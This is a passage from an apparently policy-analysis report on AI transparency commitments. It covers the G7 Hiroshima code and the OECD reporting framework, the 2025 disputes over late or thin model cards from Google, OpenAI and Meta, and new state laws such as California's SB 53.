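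The comparison is still uneven because METR keeps a public list of frameworks, but nobody seems to keep one of first model reports. The table has no date for nine of the ten signatories new to such promises. If several of them published their first safety tests in the year after May 2024, the case that the Seoul commitments prompted model reports would be much stronger than it looks from xAI's record.

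## The G7 Hiroshima code and the OECD reporting framework, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) adopted a code that kept the White House promise of a report on each new model. The Seoul text left that promise out almost seven months later. The G7 leaders had begun work on the code at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. They also promised to find a way to monitor how developers applied it, a job that later went to the OECD. As written, the code is the broadest of the three commitments on model reports, but most of the documents that companies send to the OECD are not model reports.

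### What the code asks developers to publish

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions, ranging from risk testing to the protection of personal data. Under the third, on public reporting, developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Its heading is almost the same as that of the White House commitment, and the suggested contents of the reports also follow the White House list closely.

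| | White House commitment, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | Named companies "commit" to publish | Any organisation "should" publish |
| Releases covered | Significant public releases of models more powerful than the industry frontier | All new significant releases of advanced AI systems |
| Safety tests | Evaluations, including dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible | Evaluations of safety, security, societal and human rights risks |
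| Limitations | Those that affect suitable uses | Those that affect suitable uses |
| Effects on society | Risks such as fairness and bias | The same, plus discrimination and threats to privacy |
| Adversarial testing | Results used to judge fitness to deploy | Results used to judge fitness to leave the development stage |
| Updates | No requirement | Developers should keep reports up to date |
| Intended readers | Not specified | Deployers and users, who should be able to understand the report |

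The most important difference is scope. The G7 named no models that a new release had to beat, although its definition of advanced AI systems as "the most advanced" ones sounds as narrow as the White House wording. In the earlier example, Company B's strong second-place model could escape the July pledge because it trailed the leader, but it would almost certainly fall within the Hiroshima code. Company A's cheaper successor probably would too, if it counted as "significant", a word the G7 did not define.

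In other ways the code is weaker. The G7 presented it as voluntary guidance, introduced the contents of a report with "for example", and left countries free to implement the actions in different ways. The third action also has no exception for dangerous findings, so a developer whose tests found something useful to a bioweapons maker would have to rely on the code's general language about a risk-based approach to justify withholding it.

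The G7 list of risks to test for likewise begins with the subjects of the White House commitments: weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The G7 then added threats to democratic values, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community. Inflection AI, one of the first White House signatories, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July".

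So the G7 largely gave international backing to an American text that already resembled OpenAI's practice. Any effect of the code should show up in the few items the G7 added, such as human rights risks and the duty to keep reports up to date. Nobody seems to have checked whether system cards changed on those points after October 2023.

The code also has no signatories in the usual sense. Organisations, including universities and public bodies, "may endorse" it, but the G7 attached no list of those that had. A developer that never endorsed the code broke no promise by ignoring it. Fifteen months later, companies could commit to the code by reporting to the OECD, which was the closest equivalent to signing it.

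### How the OECD collects reports

G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD in March 2024 to find ways to monitor the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part. They included AI developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year.

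After the pilot, the OECD set out to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for organisations that took part. It launched the framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies committed in advance to file a report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other seven were Japanese. The first deadline for reports was 15 April.

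Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, made the most detailed independent study of the scheme, whose initials stand for Hiroshima AI Process. They count 39 questions in seven sections:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages those risks and secures its information.
3. Whether it publishes reports on its AI systems' capabilities and limits.
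4. How it governs AI internally and handles incidents.
5. How it tells users that content comes from AI.
6. What it invests in safety research.
7. How it uses AI to benefit people more widely.

The third section, the one relevant to system cards, covers whether the organisation publishes clear reports, how often it updates them, how it handles significant new releases, and which of the code's suggested items the reports include. Most questions are open-ended, and there is no page limit.

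Under the rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must answer every question in the reporting framework, declare that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. Before the OECD publishes the whole submission, its secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work. The secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

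A company could therefore exaggerate its testing and pass every check, though it would be publishing the false claim under its own name. The check for blank answers is also easy to satisfy. Several organisations marked more than one question "not applicable", and in about a third of the first 24 submissions, some answers referred back to earlier ones.

An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire is listed under the "HAIP Brand", a page on the OECD's website that shows its name, logo and report. The OECD says the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that fails to refile, ignores a request for more information, files inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with them. This is a stronger penalty than any in the White House commitments. But the secretariat does not check the substance of the answers, so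 it would probably need a journalist, a researcher or a rival to point out a problem.

### Who reported in the first round

Published counts of the first round differ because they refer to different dates.

| Date | Reports | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | The first batch the OECD published |
| September 2025 | 20 | The reports analysed in an OECD paper |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | All reports published by then |
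| End of 2025 | 25 | The whole first round |

OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first batch, lists 20 names but includes Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, twice. In *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, dates the batch to 22 April and counts 17 organisations. Its list leaves out two of the smallest, MGOIT and West Lake Research. By late November five more organisations had filed: Amazon, the Japanese companies Abeja and Hitachi, the Danish company Milestone, and TELUS Digital.

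The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) says that the 2025 paper analysed all 25 reports. The paper's abstract gives the number as 20, and the paper came out before some of the others existed, so its findings do not cover the last five.

Nine of the 24 organisations in the study by Bogen and colleagues were Japanese and seven were American. None was from Britain, France or Italy, which are also G7 members. Eighteen were large enterprises. The other six included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, whose 14-page report was four pages longer than Anthropic's.

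The next table covers the main Western frontier developers. Its page counts come from the list of submissions that Bogen and colleagues published with their study. The last column shows which companies had pledged by May 2026 to file under a revised version of the framework (OECD, 2026).

| Developer | Filed by late November 2025? | Length | Pledged to file under the 2026 version? |
|---|---|---|---|
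| Amazon | Yes | 23 pages | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 pages | No |
| Cohere | No | – | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 28 pages | No |
| Meta | No | – | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | 60 pages | Yes |
| Mistral | No | – | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 pages | Yes |
| xAI | No | – | No |

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta filed. Of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, only Meta and Inflection did not file, although Inflection had welcomed the code. Chinese developers could not take part. Organisations must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an international body now merged into the OECD's work), or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China is in none of these groups.

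Some companies that joined the wider Hiroshima process did not file a report either. Japan has built a "Partners' Community" of companies and other bodies that support the process, partly by encouraging developers to file. IBM and Adobe belong to it, but neither was among the 24 that filed.

Of the 13 companies that had promised in advance to file, 12 were in the April batch, and Amazon followed later in the year. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks had worked in a similar way. In both cases the government body had asked for a specific document by a specific date, so a missing one would have been obvious.

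### What the reports showed about transparency

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is the OECD's analysis of 20 submissions. Its main finding on transparency was that practice depends on the customer. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that sell to consumers publish model cards, system cards and reports on the whole organisation, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Most participants worked with governments and universities, but fewer had ties with civil society groups.

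Disclosure about training data was even less consistent. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's first look at the reports, found thorough documentation for some open-weight models and less from other developers, especially business suppliers. Larger companies tended to have more developed methods of testing for risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had also set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, in line with the Seoul commitments.

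These findings rest on the companies' own accounts, which the OECD did not verify. The submissions are also hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported wide variation between them, partly because the form had so little structure. Bogen and colleagues agreed. Submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took some other approach.

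Some participants said they took part as a diplomatic signal that they accepted international norms, while others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. These reasons correspond fairly well to the commitment effect, anticipation of law and customer demand, so the participants do not point to a single cause. Hersey also noted that companies often cited European Union legislation as a guide to how they govern AI, which fits anticipation of law. But these are reasons for sending a report to the OECD, and a company might have different ones for publishing a system card.

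Many participants said the main benefit was internal, because completing the form made technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. Companies could also measure themselves against their peers. Participants objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, saying it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. The objection has some force, since a company that admits to a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But companies also have an interest in avoiding a ranking, because it would make it much easier for outsiders to see who had disclosed least.

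### A company's report and a model's report

A submission to the OECD describes a whole organisation, unlike a system card. Bogen and colleagues call the framework a "bird's-eye view" of how an institution develops and uses AI. Organisations could choose how much to write about particular models, and some told the OECD they were unsure what it wanted. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on specific models, and only one wrote mainly about specific models.

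OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed on the day of the deadline, shows how HAIP reports and system cards fit together. In response to a question about how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, OpenAI describes its use of outside testers in general terms, with GPT-4o as an example, and refers the reader to the GPT-4o system card for a detailed description. The answer contains no test results; the testers' findings and GPT-4o's results on the hacking challenges are in the card.

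OpenAI answers the question on public reporting in the same way. It says that it publishes system cards for its frontier models and "other significant launches", and links to 11 cards and one addendum, starting with DALL·E 2 in 2022. Unlike an individual card, the answer also includes a general rule for when OpenAI writes one, which is "typically" for significant releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks".

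That rule is narrower than the Hiroshima code, which covers all new significant releases. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that millions of people use could go without a card if it is neither the most capable nor risky in a new way, and the word "typically" allows further exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo is also missing from this list. The form does not require companies to list the models they have released, so a reader who did not already know about GPT-4 Turbo could not tell that it was missing.

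The same question covers how often a company updates its reports, and OpenAI's answer does not give a frequency. The secretariat apparently treated the question as answered. OpenAI says its cards describe training data sources only "at a high level", to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's submission contains information that would be out of place in a system card. The company explains that a board committee oversees decisions about risk, that a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches, and that it logs reported incidents and has a dedicated team for insider threats. Anyone judging whether OpenAI is well run would want to know this, and would otherwise have to piece it together from many cards and policies.

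The two documents also differ in timing, since a system card is tied to a release and an organisation files with the OECD once a year. If a developer filed in April and launched an undocumented model in May, its submission would still count as complete and current until the following April. Readers can therefore use the framework to confirm that a company regularly publishes model reports, but not to check whether it published one for its latest model.

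### Did anyone start publishing model reports because of the framework?

There does not appear to be a documented case of the OECD framework prompting a developer to start publishing safety information on its models. The five frontier developers that filed in 2025 had all done so before the framework opened. Amazon, the last of them to publish a full report, released its report on Nova two months before the launch. At least eight of the 12 documents that OpenAI linked in its filing were also older than the framework.

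Any effect is more likely to have been among the Japanese companies. NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks all build their own language models, and none of them had signed the White House or Seoul commitments. For them the OECD questionnaire may have been the first formal request from an international body to say whether they published reports on their models' limits. Checking whether they began publishing such reports afterwards would require a dated list of their model reports, which nobody seems to have compiled.

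Even there, the questionnaire's design makes a large effect unlikely. A business supplier can truthfully answer that it gives this information to its clients under contract, and the secretariat will accept that. Bogen and colleagues suggest that taking part could encourage organisations with less mature processes to improve their internal risk management, and give more experienced ones a reason to reflect and coordinate. Either might eventually make it easier to write a system card, but neither requires the company to publish one. In their survey of people working on AI, which drew 110 responses, they asked organisations that had filed whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but not whether those organisations had begun to report on individual models.

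The framework might still spread system cards more slowly, through imitation. Companies can read one another's submissions, and a company that has to describe its public reporting in the same format as OpenAI or Google may be embarrassed by how little it has to say. The OECD hopes for something like this, since it describes the reports as examples for peers to learn from. If system cards did spread this way, it would be very hard to say how much credit belonged to the G7.

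The framework clearly produced the submissions. Without it, OpenAI would have had little reason to write 30 pages about its governance following the order of a G7 questionnaire. The commitment therefore had an effect, but on a different document from the one described in the code's third action.

Some supporters of the process think it should lead to law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step. But in June 2025 it told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable rules.

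### Version 2.0 and the smaller firms

By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group, which Japan set up for governments that support the Hiroshima process. By May 2026, 25 organisations had reported under the framework. An article in the French business magazine Alliancy, *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, called this a modest result for an initiative backed by the G7.

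The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form has fewer open-ended questions. Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. Model developers, application developers and deployers answer different questions, as participants in the first round suggested. The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and linked the form to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

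Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the streamlined process would particularly help small and medium enterprises, according to IT-Online. Large companies usually have compliance staff, but a small firm might have had to take an engineer off other work to answer the old form's 39 questions.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch. Many of them are French, including Mistral, the consultancy Capgemini and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No French organisation was among the 24 in the first round, when Japanese companies were the largest group. Japan founded the process and France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so encouragement from an organisation's own government probably has a large influence on who takes part. Mistral and Cohere are the most interesting newcomers for model reports because both are frontier developers that were not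 in the first round. Google and Anthropic were not on the pledge list, though an organisation can file a report without pledging first.

The OECD received 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. Even if all of them came from organisations that had pledged, more than a third of the pledges were still outstanding. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but later moved the deadline to 15 January 2027, possibly to give slower organisations time to file.

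As more organizations of more kinds take part, the framework has less to do with system cards. RATP has good reason to explain how it uses AI, but nobody expects it to publish safety tests of a frontier model. Version 2.0 could fully meet its own goals, with hundreds of small firms describing their practices, without affecting what the few leading developers publish about their models.

The early findings on AI agents in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* show that the new format is useful for comparing practices across organisations. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying the risks. Eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, and one of these is a business with fewer than ten employees. Researchers could not have produced these totals from system cards, because most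 of these organisations have no reason to write them. But a customer who wants to know how a particular agent behaved in testing will still need a report on that agent.

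## Late and missing model reports in 2025

The first OECD filings were due on 15 April 2025. Google had promised to submit one and had also signed the White House and Seoul commitments. By the deadline, its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been available for three weeks, but Google had published no safety results for it. That spring, critics also accused OpenAI and Meta of late, missing or thin reports. The companies' replies show how they interpreted their promises.

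### Gemini 2.5 Pro, date by date

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5, which it labelled "experimental", on 25 March 2025. In the announcement, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" but did not mention safety tests (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan and developers in Google AI Studio could use it immediately. A few days later, Google opened it to all its free users, according to TIME.

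When Fortune asked where the model's safety report was, a Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google would first collect feedback from a limited release, then publish a model card at the production launch.

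| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | 0 |
| 2 April | Google says a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds dangerous-capability results and mentions unnamed outside testers | 34 |
| 17 June | Google publishes the full technical report | 84 |
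| 29 August | TIME publishes the names of four outside testers, which Google had supplied | 157 |

Google's 16 April *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long by Fortune's count and mostly covers the model's design, data and benchmark scores. It gives safety results only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, it reports that the new model broke Google's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often, but not how often either model broke them. The card doesn't mention outside testers, and it has no red-teaming results or discussion of bias, both of which the White House text asks for.

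Google added the dangerous-capability results on 28 April and revised the card again on 9 May. By then, at least a month after people began using the model, Google was reporting that it had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm, so that it has time to prepare. The version released in March had solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but that later models might in the foreseeable future.

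The revised card also mentions outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gives only Google's internal results. This matters most for chemistry, because Google left the open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks to the outside testers. The safety scores also changed. The April card listed a 4.2-point improvement on image prompts for the March model, while the May card listed 0.8 points for the same model. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that the figures were not comparable.

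Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June. A model-tracking site's page on *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives the same date for the final version's release, so Google followed its stated plan to publish the full report once the model was generally available.

### Had Google finished its tests?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for Google's thin April model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or it might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the full launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

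Google's statements leave it unclear whether it ran dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 before release. On 2 April the spokesperson named two kinds of pre-release testing, development evaluations and assurance evaluations, but did not mention the dangerous-capability tests in Google's safety framework. The April card listed those tests among the work done "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped that phrase and described the dangerous-capability tests separately. It also said its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

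That would be a coherent reason to release the model before finishing its dangerous-capability tests. But Google never said it had done so, and the change of wording could be ordinary editing. Outsiders had to guess by comparing two versions of a document, though Google could have told them in a sentence.

### When the UK AI Security Institute got the model

Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the institute or its American counterpart had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer.

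Google answered almost five months later. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March. British officials therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it. TIME does not give the exact date the institute received the model, and it is unclear whether the private testers had it any earlier. In the same exchange, a Google spokesperson described the institute's checks as part of the company's "development process", which would lead most readers to think they took place before the release.

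### The critics' case under three pledges

The critics had good reason to say that the White House commitment covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the narrow wording of July 2023 covers models more powerful than the industry frontier, and Google had claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was one. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* made this point within days of the release, which it called one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. The complaint about timing was weaker, because the commitment sets no deadline. The better criticism is that the model card published on 16 April still lacked several things Google had agreed a report should include.

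The Hiroshima code asks for a report on every significant new release, which clearly includes the model. Google's obligation is less clear. Nolan and Kahn treat the company as having accepted the code in October 2023, while the campaign group PauseAI (2025) dates Google's signature to 2025 and alleges a breach "at least in spirit". The code had no list of signatories, so the clearest sign that Google accepted it is the report the company sent to the OECD. That 28-page report covers Google's general practice and could not replace a report on its newest model.

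Critics relied most on the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of clause I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated clause VIII, on explaining how outsiders such as governments take part. Clause I requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late did not clearly breach it. The argument from clause VIII is stronger. Google could have complied by stating that no government had tested the model before release. Instead it left a direct question unanswered for months, and its card referred only to "third party external testers".

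Google could reply that the clause does not require names or an explanation for each model. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it would let a company satisfy a transparency clause while telling the public almost nothing.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME counted 60 signatories, and the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford signed the letter. PauseAI UK's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign.

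The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They made three demands:

- Google should define deployment so that any publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
- It should state, for each release, which governments and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

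The letter slightly overstates Google's delay, since the card appeared after 22 days, not a month. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, admitted that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that outsiders including the institute had checked its models. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the company also stood by its testing and reporting processes. In April it had called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Google did not explain in any of these statements how a three-week delay, or the silence about the institute, was consistent with the wording of the pledges.

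### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

In early February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. It was available to subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan. On 7 February OpenAI promised to publish a card "before we expand access". The card came 22 days after the launch by TIME's count, as OpenAI was opening the tool to its cheaper paid plans, so the company kept its promise.

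OpenAI made that promise in the same document that reaffirmed its voluntary commitments, so it evidently saw no conflict between them. It was also more forthcoming than Google had been. OpenAI gave Transformer's editor some information about the safety tests when he asked, whereas Google had not replied to him about Gemini by the time he published.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April and decided not to publish a report for it. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days later, with a system card.

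On the evidence available, GPT-4.1 was behind the leaders. Google's May card lists it at 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 63.8% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the bar in the White House wording rises with the industry, OpenAI therefore probably owed no report for GPT-4.1, like the company with the cheaper successor in the earlier three-release example.

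OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 also matched its filing to the OECD, dated the day after the model's release, in which the company said it typically writes cards for releases that advance the frontier or bring new kinds of risk. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had rated as medium risk for persuasion in that model's card. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether its risks had grown along with its abilities.

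That same week OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release under its safety framework. The White House text did not prevent this change, which is likely to affect what later cards contain. The pledge to publish safety evaluations covers only those a company "conducted", so a company that tests for fewer risks has less to publish.

Meta released Llama 4 with a model card in April 2025, and critics objected to the card's contents. Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AI safety researchers also criticised. Meta published a full paper three months after the Llama 3 card, but it does not seem to have done this for Llama 4. Press accounts of the criticism quote no explanation from Meta, which may have thought the short card sufficient.

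### What counts as a release

The complaints about Google and OpenAI stem from a disagreement over when a model has been released. Google considered the report due at the production launch, OpenAI tied it to wider access, and the lawmakers wanted it as soon as the public could use the model.

Google's position is the hardest to defend, because the model did not change between the "experimental" and "preview" stages. The benchmark scores in the 16 April card came from the version released on 25 March, and Google gave the results as of March 2025. Google called that version "Preview" in the April card but "Experimental (03-25)" in the May card. Users could therefore learn nothing from the change of label, and Google had much of the material for a card when it announced the model.

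Doshi's argument has some merit when a developer gives a rough model to a few hundred testers, since the developer may learn about its flaws from them and a report written beforehand would soon be out of date. The argument fails once hundreds of millions of people can use the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released it "as an experimental model only". If experimental models are exempt, a company could keep a powerful model experimental until its successor arrived and never report on it.

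OpenAI's case for waiting was better, since far fewer people had access to Deep Research, but anyone willing to pay could use it, including people who wanted to misuse it. If a report is meant to let outsiders judge risks before they arise, the price of a subscription is a poor reason to delay it. The White House text also slightly favours the critics, since it counted Amazon's limited preview of Titan as a released model.

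The companies' reading of the White House text is the better one on cheaper models, but their policy may still be a mistake, because businesses often build products on these models and use them at large scale. A short addendum could cover many of them with little extra work. Google's promise of a fuller report only "once per model family" raises a similar problem. Bankston warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model, so a single report on the family might miss their risks.

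### Pledges without a sponsor

President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that pro-growth policies should come before safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. TIME reported that Britain's plans for AI legislation were delayed as the government tried to align with Washington. No official in either country appears to have publicly demanded the missing reports.

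The companies did not withdraw their pledges, however. OpenAI reaffirmed its commitments after the order was gone, and Google insisted that it was keeping its own. Either could have pointed out that the administration that brokered the White House promises had left office, but both evidently preferred to argue that they were complying.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the lapses on growing pressure to be first, and thought that safety standards were falling across the industry. Some lapses came before the pledges lost their political backing, although the timing gives some support to the idea that the pledges weakened as a result. GPT-4 Turbo had no card of its own and GPT-4o's card was 87 days late, both while President Biden was in office. *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who complained that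 Google had published no such information for Gemini 2.0 either. Google began releasing that family in December 2024, before the change of government.

Neither Google nor OpenAI faced a formal penalty for publishing late, but the pledges gave critics a text to quote. Transformer's article set the White House wording beside Google's announcement, and the lawmakers cited clause VIII by number. Google did not reply to Transformer before the article came out, but it did give statements to Fortune and TIME. Some critics read the pledges more strictly than the wording supports, since none of the three texts requires a report on launch day. Companies may care more about what the public thinks they promised than about the exact clause.

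The clearest result was the disclosure about the UK AI Security Institute. Google declined to give that information in April but provided it in August, when a reporter asked again just before the letter appeared. Google could have ignored the question much more easily without clause VIII. The commitment therefore had a small but real effect, but it took a campaign group, 60 politicians and a magazine to bring it about.

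### Did reports come faster afterwards?

The table lists the disputed releases and the flagship models that followed them. A lag of "none" means the company published a report on launch day.

| Company | Model | Release | First safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card | None |
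| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Model card | None |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card, criticised as thin | None |
| OpenAI | Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No report of its own | – |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | System card | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | System card | None |

Google's dates come from its public list of cards, which gives the day each card was last updated. A card last updated on launch day must have been ready by then. Willison linked to the Gemini 3 Pro card on the day of the model's release, which independently confirms that it was available. Google launched that model as a preview too, so it was no longer treating the preview label as a reason to delay the card. Meta released no new flagship model in the rest of 2025, so there is no later Meta release to compare.

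Reports on the next flagships came faster. xAI also sped up, from a 42-day delay for Grok 4 to same-day cards for its next two releases. It is less certain how much of this the criticism caused. OpenAI had usually published on launch day before 2025, so Deep Research may have been an exception that would not have recurred even without the criticism. Google had also published a report with Gemini 1.0.

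Google's list suggests that its routine changed before the lawmakers wrote. The cards for two smaller Gemini 2.0 models are dated 10 and 15 April 2025, in the same fortnight as the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter and the same day Google opened that model to subscribers on its most expensive plan. OpenAI had thought that a card could come later for this kind of limited paid launch. Press criticism in April could have prompted Google's change, as could the European Union rules for general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August.

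By 2026 Google was routinely publishing cards for its cheaper models. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives 2 September as the release date of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model's card has the same date. All four Flash models in that run have cards, whose dates also span 106 days. Google's practice goes well beyond what the White House text requires and covers the kind of model for which OpenAI declined to write a card in 2025.

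Google does not appear to have published a definition of deployment or a timetable for future reports, the letter's first two demands. It has made a habit of publishing cards the same day it releases a model, but it could stop without breaking any rule it has announced.

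## From pledges to legal duties, 2025 and 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a report on each one no later than the day they release it. Google would now risk breaking that law if it stopped publishing model cards on launch day. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's. The European Union asks developers for more information than any of the three states, though most of it goes to regulators.

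| Law | Who must report | What the public gets | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | A summary of the training data and, in some cases, of the safety report | From 2 August 2025 for new models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report, with safety results from large developers only | By release, since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
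| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | By release, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | The same, plus a yearly audit report from large developers | By release, from 2027 or 2028 (the text is unclear) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

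### California's transparency report

*California SB 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model.

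Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report, which would fit on one page and requires no test results. It gives the company's website and contact details, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
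- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else the company did to follow its safety framework.

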